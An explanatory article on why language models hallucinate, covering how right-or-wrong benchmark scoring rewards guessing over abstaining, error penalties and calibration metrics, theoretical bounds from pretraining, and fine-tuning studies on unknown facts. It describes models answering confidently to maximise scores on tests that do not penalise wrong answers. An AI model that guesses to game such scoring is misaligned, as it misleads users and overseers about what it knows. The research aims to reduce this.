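# How training without a penalty for guessing affects whether language models express uncertainty

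## Why guessing pays when wrong answers cost nothing

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. They sometimes answer a question with a plausible false statement presented as fact, an error that researchers call a hallucination. This may be partly due to how developers score answers when they train and test models. Developers usually give a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same score as a wrong answer. Guessing, which means giving a specific answer with little reason to think it correct, can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it.

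*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports what three chatbots answered in November 2025 when asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it said trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none admitted ignorance or asked for more context. Models sometimes guess even when told to answer only if they know. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), describes giving a DeepSeek model that instruction and asking for Adam Kalai's birthday. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

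During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate written example answers. In preference training, people compare answers, and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning on correctness, the model attempts questions with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever produced a correct one. Developers also test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. Pretraining does not score answers, although it leaves a model with a tendency to err that has its own statistical causes. Scoring affects the model later, mostly through reinforcement learning and the choice between models.

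A model can show doubt by abstaining (declining to answer), by hedging with words such as "probably" or "I would guess", or by giving its probability of being correct, called its stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues note that stating a probability can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". Under right-or-wrong marking, a grader who checks only the answer will usually give "probably Lima" the same point as "Lima", so hedging usually doesn't change the score, but a model that abstains has no chance of earning the point.

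### What a guess is worth

Let p be the probability that a model's best answer is correct. Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, so the expected score for answering is p. Abstaining also scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above 0. A blind pick among four options scores 0.25 on average. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, gives the example of guessing someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On a thousand such questions, a model that always guesses can expect two or three points, while a model that always abstains gets none.

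Kalai and colleagues state the general result as Observation 1. They call a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1, gives at least one response a 1, and gives every abstention a 0. The test-taker does not know which responses the grader will accept, but whatever they believe about it, some other response has a higher expected score than abstaining.

The set of plausible responses is finite, and the grader accepts at least one of them. If the test-taker assigns each response a probability of being accepted, those probabilities must add up to at least 1. At least one response therefore has a probability above zero, which gives it a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero.

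The case for guessing depends largely on the assumption that some available answer is right, which is safest on a multiple-choice test. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which examines four prominent benchmarks, distinguishes multiple-choice questions from open ones. On multiple-choice questions, a random pick has a strictly higher expected score than abstaining, even for a model that knows nothing. On open questions, guessing has the advantage once the model has any signal above noise. If all of the model's candidate answers are hopeless, guessing and abstaining both score zero, so the scoring still gives no reason to abstain. This comparison shows only which response scores best, not how strongly training pushes a model towards it. An expected gain of 1/365 of a point presumably has a weak effect.

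On real tests, the lack of a penalty for wrong answers can decide which model looks better. Kalai and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. If a right answer earns one point, the two models would tie with a penalty of about 0.08 points per wrong answer, and GPT-5-mini would score higher with any larger penalty.

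### Putting a price on wrong answers

Let L be the error penalty, the points lost for a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1 and an abstention 0. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p)L.

This is positive when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which is to say when p > L/(1 + L). The quantity on the right is the correctness threshold, t. Above it answering beats abstaining, and below it abstaining wins. Take a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and apply the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues use in their experiments:

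| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering, if abstaining earns 0 | Expected score for answering, if errors cost nothing | Reward for abstaining that gives the same choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Abstain |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Abstain |

One point is already more than it takes. For this model any penalty above 3/7 of a point makes abstaining the better choice.

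Rewarding abstention creates the same incentive as penalizing errors. If a test gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a mistake, the test-taker only has to compare p with t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this to the penalty scheme, where a correct answer still earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a mistake earns −t/(1 − t), which equals −L. The rescaling never changes which response is best. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, it is best to answer only when more than 75% likely to be right.

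The formula does not determine what the penalty L should be. The right value depends on how much harm an error would do, and an invented weight limit for an elevator does more harm than an invented acronym. A model also cannot adjust to a penalty unless the prompt includes it. The proposed remedy is the open rubric, a test question that includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions.

Some human exams adopted penalties for wrong answers, or an equivalent rule, much earlier than language model tests did. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC tests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. The instructions stated the rule, so candidates could work out when a guess was worth the risk.

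Engineers have a version of this rule too. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of labelling it. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong label, 0 to a correct label and c to a rejection. The system should reject whenever its most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less. Subtracting each penalty from 1 gives the abstention reward again, with t = 1 − c. Right-or-wrong marking is the extreme case c = 1, where a rejection is penalized as much as an error and the threshold drops to zero.

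Charoenphakdee and colleagues add that the rule does not require an exact probability. If the penalty for rejection is 0.2, the system only has to determine whether the top probability exceeds 0.8, and whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 does not matter. But a model that faces many different penalties needs more precise estimates of its chances of being right.

### Confidence that matches the facts

The usual standard for judging a model's confidence is calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with 80% confidence. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. The same should hold at every other level of confidence, just as it should rain on about 30% of the days when a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

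Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar confidence, averaged across the groups and weighted by their size. A perfect score is zero. The Brier score, for which lower is also better, is computed for each answer as the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

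Suppose a model answers five questions with a stated confidence of 90% and gets four right, then answers five more at 60% and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. For the Brier score, each correct answer at 90% contributes 0.01 and the wrong one 0.81, while each correct answer at 60% contributes 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36. The total is 2.25, an average of 0.225. If the model had stated 80% and 40%, matching its accuracy in each group, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.20.

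A second model that gets the same six questions right but states 60% confidence every time would also have an ECE of 0. But its Brier score would be 0.24, worse than the overconfident model's 0.225, because it states the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made this point about the weather: agreement between forecasts and frequencies is not enough to show that the forecasts are useful. Brier's example has ten real forecasts over a period in which it rained three times. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a forecaster who says 30% every day. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice those of the version above.)

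The score also removes the temptation to exaggerate. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states q, the expected Brier score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

If a model states probability q for an answer that is correct with probability p, its expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The model's statement affects only the first term, which is zero only when q equals p. With p = 0.3, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 0% gives 0.30 and stating 90% gives 0.57. Under this score, a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is, in Brier's words, "fooling nobody but himself". A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, as it does here. A rule that uses the absolute difference instead of the squared difference is not proper. Under that rule, the same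 model expects 0.42 for an honest 30% and 0.30 for a false 0%, so it gets a better score by claiming false certainty.

*Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) applies this kind of scoring to classroom tests. Students report how probable they think an answer is, and they maximise their expected score if and only if they report honestly. The method covers questions where students must supply the answer themselves, as chatbots usually must.

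Shuford calculated how guessing affects an ordinary exam in *How to Shorten a Test and Increase Its Reliability and Validity*, a report on work from late 1966 and early 1967. The calculation assumes that each person knows some of the answers and guesses the rest. More guessing makes the scores less reliable, but even a test with no validity can produce fairly consistent scores if people differ in how they guess. The lead of o4-mini over GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA looks like a mild case of the same effect, a ranking that partly reflects willingness to guess.

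### Calibrated and still answering

Calibration by itself does not prevent errors. A model that states 30% confidence on every answer and gets 30% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but 70% of its answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, which has zero calibration error but hallucinates on every question. A model that always states 0% confidence but is always right never hallucinates, even though its calibration error is the worst possible.

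In practice, too, a more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a 5-layer one but much more overconfident. OpenAI argues that expressing uncertainty correctly can even be easier for a weaker model. For example, a small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

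If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, even a perfectly calibrated model does best by answering every question. Its expected score from answering equals its probability of being correct, which is never below the zero it would get for abstaining.

The evidence on how models act on their doubts is mixed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model's confidence tracked its error rate closely, with a correlation of −0.97 across groups of answers. In 1,000 trials without any instruction about when to abstain, it declined some questions, but the fitted boundary between abstaining and answering was only 38.6% confidence. By the threshold formula, a test-taker would behave this way if each wrong answer lost about 0.63 points. Gemma therefore doesn't always guess,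 which counts against the simplest version of the incentive explanation, but it still answers when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a weaker link when models had to weigh their confidence against a stated penalty. As the penalty rose, the models increasingly answered when their own stated confidence implied that abstaining would score better. The mismatch was greatest on two sets of very hard questions, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Poor calibration cannot explain the mismatch, because the researchers compared each decision with the confidence the model had stated.

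## What next-word prediction teaches about uncertainty

Pretraining seems to be an exception to the incentive described so far, because it penalizes misplaced confidence. At each point in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss, called cross-entropy, is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 4.6 when q is 0.01, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. Like the Brier score, cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the lowest expected loss by giving each token its true probability, yet models trained this way still make up people's birthdays.

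Suppose a training text contains the words "Her birthday is", and nothing else in the data reveals the date. If each date is a single token, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That loss is ln 365, or about 5.9. If the model put 90% on 7 March and divided the rest evenly among the other dates, its expected loss would rise to about 8.2. Training therefore pushes the model towards an even spread, which accurately reflects the lack of information about the date.

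But the program draws one date from the spread and prints "Her birthday is 7 March", in the same words it would use for a well-known fact, so a reader never sees the spread. The date is wrong 364 times out of 365. Printing the most probable date instead of drawing one at random would still hide the uncertainty. Cross-entropy rewards good probabilities but doesn't require the printed sentence to convey them.

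Training text also contains many admissions of ignorance, and a model learns to write those too, but each one records what its writer didn't know. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a perfectly calibrated model. Let α be the probability that a training text answers a given question instead of abstaining. If the model has never seen the answer, it abstains with probability 1 − α and otherwise picks an answer at random. Asked for an unfamiliar birthday, with α = 0.9 and 365 possible dates, it abstains 10% of the time, gives the right date about 0.25% of the time and gives a wrong one almost 90% of the time. It also abstains 10% of the time on a birthday it has memorised, so its abstentions don't depend on whether it has learned the answer. Adding more abstentions to the training text would reduce this model's errors, but the model would also withhold more answers that it has learned.

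### Writing compared with judging

A base model, which has only gone through pretraining, could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by copying passages of error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues note that both strategies fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to approximate the whole distribution of the text. To show that a model pursuing this goal will make errors, they relate writing to the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid.

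The argument divides a finite set of plausible texts into a set V of |V| valid texts and a set E of |E| errors. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors. The model has its own distribution p̂, and err is the probability that a text drawn from p̂ is an error.

The judging task uses a mixture in which half the examples come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can act as the judge. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise labels it an error. The misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"), is the share of the mixture that it labels wrongly. Theorem 1 then holds for any model:

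err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, compares texts drawn from the model with training texts. It is the difference between the shares of each to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold 1/|E|.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model writes errors. The first is to label an error as valid. Such an error has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the mixture, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight.

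The second mistake is to label a valid text as an error because the model gives it too little probability. Suppose training texts below the threshold have a total probability of 30%. The model must then put 30% of its own probability, give or take δ, on texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account for very little of this, at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest falls on errors.

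The bound can be very tight, as it is for a single unknown birthday. If the training text always gives the date, there is one valid answer and 364 errors. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge labels every date an error. The judge is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the mixture, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. Theorem 1 therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

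A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. If that response appears only 10% of the time in the training text, the model's δ is 0.9, which cancels the rest of the bound. The model avoids errors by departing from the distribution it is pretrained to match.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling so that the total is 1 again. They show that δ is the size of the slope of the cross-entropy loss at s = 1. If δ is not zero, a slight adjustment in one direction or the other would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment. A small δ does not require the model to have learned any language, since a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

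### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 ties errors in writing to errors in judging, and judging is hardest where there is no pattern to learn. Spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday does not. Theorem 3 covers this case. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. For N training examples, it states that with a probability of at least 99%

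err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term accounts for chance variation in which examples the training data include, and δ is again the calibration gap, now measured across questions.

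The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, roughly 20% of future sightings should be of new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday examples in a training set concern a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in the set, roughly 20% of future questions will concern birthdays missing from it. A calibrated base model should then give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

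The guaranteed error rate depends on the number of training examples. With perfect calibration and a billion examples, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 18.9%. With a million, it guarantees only 7.7%, because the allowance for luck is larger. But the bound can't be improved much, because a calibrated model that abstains 1 − α of the time has an error rate close to sr.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a similar bound for a setting without questions or abstentions. The newer theorem shows that including "I don't know" in the training data does not remove the bound.

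Rare facts don't explain every false answer. Country capitals appear many times in training data, and models rarely get them wrong, as the theorem would suggest. Book and article titles usually appear several times too, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They give letter counting as another example. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, could spell out the word and find the single D.

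The analysis makes the strict assumptions that the training text contains no false statements, each fact has only one possible wording, and later questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The analysis also assumes that answers have no pattern, but a real model can often narrow down an answer from related facts, which would reduce errors. Theorem 1 gives a useful bound only when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For a true-or-false question, the ratio of right to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is 1, so the bound is uninformative, although a separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions.

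The bounds apply to models that remain calibrated to their training text, so they do not show that hallucination is inevitable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* already warned against this reading. A program that answers using a calculator and a database, and otherwise writes "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Later training can teach a model to abstain, which increases δ but does not necessarily make the model's stated confidence less accurate. A model that declines every obscure birthday question no longer writes like its training text, but it can still be right 80% of the time on answers it gives with a stated confidence of 80%.

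### Testing the bound

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026) tested these relationships in models small enough to control. Miao and Kearns first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film facts such as actor, title and director. By changing how often facts repeated, they varied the share that appeared only once from 0% to 100%. As that share grew, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The slope of one half is consistent with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and the models also became less calibrated as facts that appeared once became more common.

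They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to a random part of the training data. In some cases, giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate.

Miao and Kearns tested the same idea on four small transformer models from the T5 and GPT-2 families, fine-tuning them on invented biographies with the usual next-word loss. In one run, about 28% of the facts appeared once. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations in T5-Small by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level after the repetition began, but would have kept improving slowly without it. In the GPT-2 models, repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by 8–10%, while late repetition made the models worse. Repeating examples at both stages had little effect on any of the models.

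These results are stronger evidence for the direction of the predicted effect than for its exact size. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets to estimate precisely, and they did not pretrain a large model from scratch. The repetition made the model more likely to write about facts it had learned well, and so less likely to write about ones it hadn't, but it did not help the model express uncertainty. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model could bring up the well-learned facts too often.

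### Signs of correctness in base models

A model that states a guess as fact may still contain information about how likely the guess is to be right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) looked for this information in Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters matched well with how often those answers were correct. Calibration generally improved with model size, but it became much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

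Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer open questions and then asked it whether each answer was true or false. Answers that the largest model rated more than 50% likely to be true were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without worked examples, the probabilities mostly stayed near 50% and were poorly calibrated. Showing the model examples improved the results, and on short questions, so did showing it several of its own alternative answers.

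The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. They measured the predictions with AUROC, the probability that a question the model can usually answer is ranked above one it usually can't, where 0.5 is chance. After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Its predictions for LAMBADA were uniformly low, which gave it a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. Training that included LAMBADA lowered the Brier score to 0.108, so the model had information about which LAMBADA questions it could answer, but training on trivia alone was not enough for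 it to use that information well.

Probabilities for individual tokens are hard to interpret when an answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but the probability is split among them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence over meanings instead. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

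Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, using trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they did not find that more capable models were better calibrated, though the two groups measured different things.

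Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument for a small δ. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from the answers it rates most likely, so training should already have made that correction if it was easy to learn. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction remains. They do not fully prove that pretraining finds every easy correction, so that claim rests on weaker theorems and on the experiments.

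A correction is easy only if the model can predict which answers it is likely to give before it writes the first word. That is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but not when it requires a long calculation. As the theory predicted, base models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, and they erred towards underconfidence. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the 50 attempts reached it. Preference training can also disturb calibration, usually towards overconfidence.

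In the birthday example, this kind of confidence would depend on how often the samples agree. If the model spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, fifty samples would give almost fifty different birthdays, and so very low confidence. But a user who asks once sees only one of them, and sampling fifty answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Nakkiran and colleagues also did not test whether a model can state its confidence in words.

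The model's internal activity may provide a signal that takes less computation to obtain. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) used directions in that activity to predict whether answers were correct. The predictions were more accurate for an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model than for its base version, and their accuracy peaked several layers earlier. Later training can therefore strengthen the internal signal even where it makes answer probabilities less reliable.

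### Changing the pretraining objective

If "I don't know" in ordinary text reflects the writer's ignorance, one remedy is to give the model a separate way to express its own. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) added a special token for this purpose, here called the IDK token, and changed the loss so that models would learn when to use it. No one has to label questions, because the training signal comes from the model's mistakes on ordinary text.

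When the model's most probable next token is correct, training proceeds as usual, with an extra penalty for any probability on the IDK token. When it is wrong, the method moves part of the target to the IDK token. The part it moves is

λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / probability of the top token).

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 10% and a wrong one 50%, λ is 0.4, and the target becomes 60% for the correct token and 40% for the IDK token. The factor of ½ ensures that the IDK token's share of the target never exceeds the correct token's. In early attempts without these safeguards, the model learned to predict the IDK token almost everywhere.

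Cohen and colleagues continued the pretraining of Mistral 7B, an open model, for about a billion tokens. The following percentages of all questions follow from the precision and recall they report:

| Question set | Correct before | Wrong before | Correct after | Wrong after | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 | 51.9 | 40.6 | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 | 28.8 | 65.5 | 8.5 | 26.0 |
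| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 | 54.2 | 44.3 | 17.2 | 38.5 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 64.5 | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell by more than half without any loss of correct ones. On PopQA, the model clearly abstained too often. It avoided most of its errors, but its correct answers fell by 15 percentage points. The new model would therefore score well below the old one on PopQA if only correct answers counted, but it would score higher if each wrong answer carried a penalty of about 0.26 points or more.

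Much of this gain did not require new training. Cohen and colleagues also tested a method that samples several answers from the original model and abstains unless more than half of them agree in meaning. On TriviaQA, 68.5% of the answers this method gave were correct, compared with 72.5% for the model with the IDK token, though the sampling method answered slightly more questions correctly overall. The IDK model had a larger advantage on PopQA, where 78.1% of its answers were correct, compared with 68.7% for sampling. It also generates only one answer per question, which would matter in a product with many users.

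The method failed on the two smallest models Cohen and colleagues tried, which had 70 million and 160 million parameters. At the worst point in training, the 160-million-parameter model got none of its predictions right. The IDK token was likely to appear somewhere in a long text, so the researchers had to ignore it for summaries, which were then only slightly worse. They also inspected 200 outputs from the new Mistral model that lacked the correct answer. In 68.5% of these, it gave the same wrong answer as the original model. In 16% it abstained with words such as "unknown", and in 9% the original model had been right. They did not use the new loss from the start of pretraining because it would have cost far too much.

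Later work has introduced the token during fine-tuning instead and changed its position. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compared placing it before the answer, after the answer and in place of the answer, and found that placing it after worked best overall. In that position, the model can use its answer to predict the token, rather than committing before it has written anything. The drawback is presumably that readers still see the guess, though with a warning.

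*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) tries to stop models from memorising facts. Its models learn from text in which the names of people, places and other entities are anonymised, so that they have to rely on documents supplied with the question. They were better calibrated than ordinary models, especially when those documents were incomplete or misleading. But their pretraining loss was higher at every size tested, because anonymised text is harder to predict. Pretraining alone also did not teach them to abstain, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on one set of questions, tested it on another, replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know the answer" and fine-tuned it again on the result.

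## Fine-tuning on written answers the model may not know

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate reference answers, which usually come from people or from another model. The loss is the same as in pretraining but normally applies only to the words of the answer. Any probability the model puts on a response other than the reference answer raises the loss, whether that response is a false answer or "I don't know."

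Suppose the fine-tuning data include many birthdays that were missing from the pretraining text, always with a date as the reference answer. A model that puts half of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over 365 dates has an expected loss of ln 730, or about 6.6. If it instead spreads all of its probability evenly over the dates, the loss falls to ln 365, or about 5.9, even if the model hasn't learned any of the birthdays. Training on written answers therefore favours guessing, much as right-or-wrong grading does, although nobody grades the model's answers.

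### Imitating someone who knows more

Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described how a model that imitates a better-informed person has to guess what it doesn't know, and then acts as confidently as if it had observed the facts. If the model knows more than the person, it learns to gather information it doesn't need.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to chatbots in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts from pretraining, and fine-tuning to learning a function that turns those facts into answers. One training example might ask for the genre of Star Wars. If "Sci-Fi" is in the graph, the example teaches the model to answer from the graph. Another might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the title, *Solo*, isn't in the graph, the example teaches the model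 to answer anyway, and so to make things up.

Fine-tuning may also cause the opposite error, teaching a model to withhold answers it knows. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, wrote out Schulman's argument and considered models trained to copy the answers of OpenAI's GPT models. If the GPT model abstained on a question that the copying model can answer, the copying model may learn to abstain too.

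The right reference answer therefore depends on what the model already knows. "Solo" is a good answer if the model learned the title in pretraining, but "I don't know" is better if it didn't. The people who write the answers usually can't tell whether it did. Schulman thought that imitation could teach a model to express doubt, but that teaching it when to do so would take reinforcement learning.

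A reader commenting on Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than before. But that comparison doesn't separate reference answers the base model knew from those it didn't, and Schulman's argument depends on this difference. Two groups of researchers separated them in 2024.

### Teaching a model new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which questions Google's PaLM 2-S model could already answer. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they took the most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, as was the case for 36% of the questions.

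They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned only a few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions was lower. A linear formula fitted the results well:

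accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the data thus lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy could fall much more on the facts that the base model had known best. A model trained only on unknown facts got 95.6% of these right at the best stopping point but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy also fell, though less steeply, on kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

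Gekhman and colleagues took the effect on unrelated questions as a sign that the model had learned to give answers without a basis in its knowledge. But the model answered every test question, so a fall in accuracy could equally mean that it had forgotten facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested these explanations against each other in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They first reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. After they trained it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. When they trained it on known facts alone, accuracy stayed level.

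They then taught the model which countries various invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes lowered it by no more than 4. If the harm came from learning a general habit of guessing, both kinds should have done similar damage, since the model knew nothing about either. New facts seem instead to interfere with stored facts about similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding by Sun and colleagues that the words of a newly learned answer become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

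The results of Kaplan and colleagues are evidence against the idea that fine-tuned models get known facts wrong because they have learned to guess. They are weaker evidence about unknown facts, the main subject of Schulman's argument, because the experiments measured forgetting and not abstention. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the forgetting was largely avoidable. When they added a penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself, the drop in accuracy shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, the penalty reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

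### How unfamiliar examples set the default response

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied fine-tuning on questions the model can't answer. The model has little information linking such a question to its reference answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues proposed that the model later makes the same kind of blind guess whenever a question is unfamiliar.

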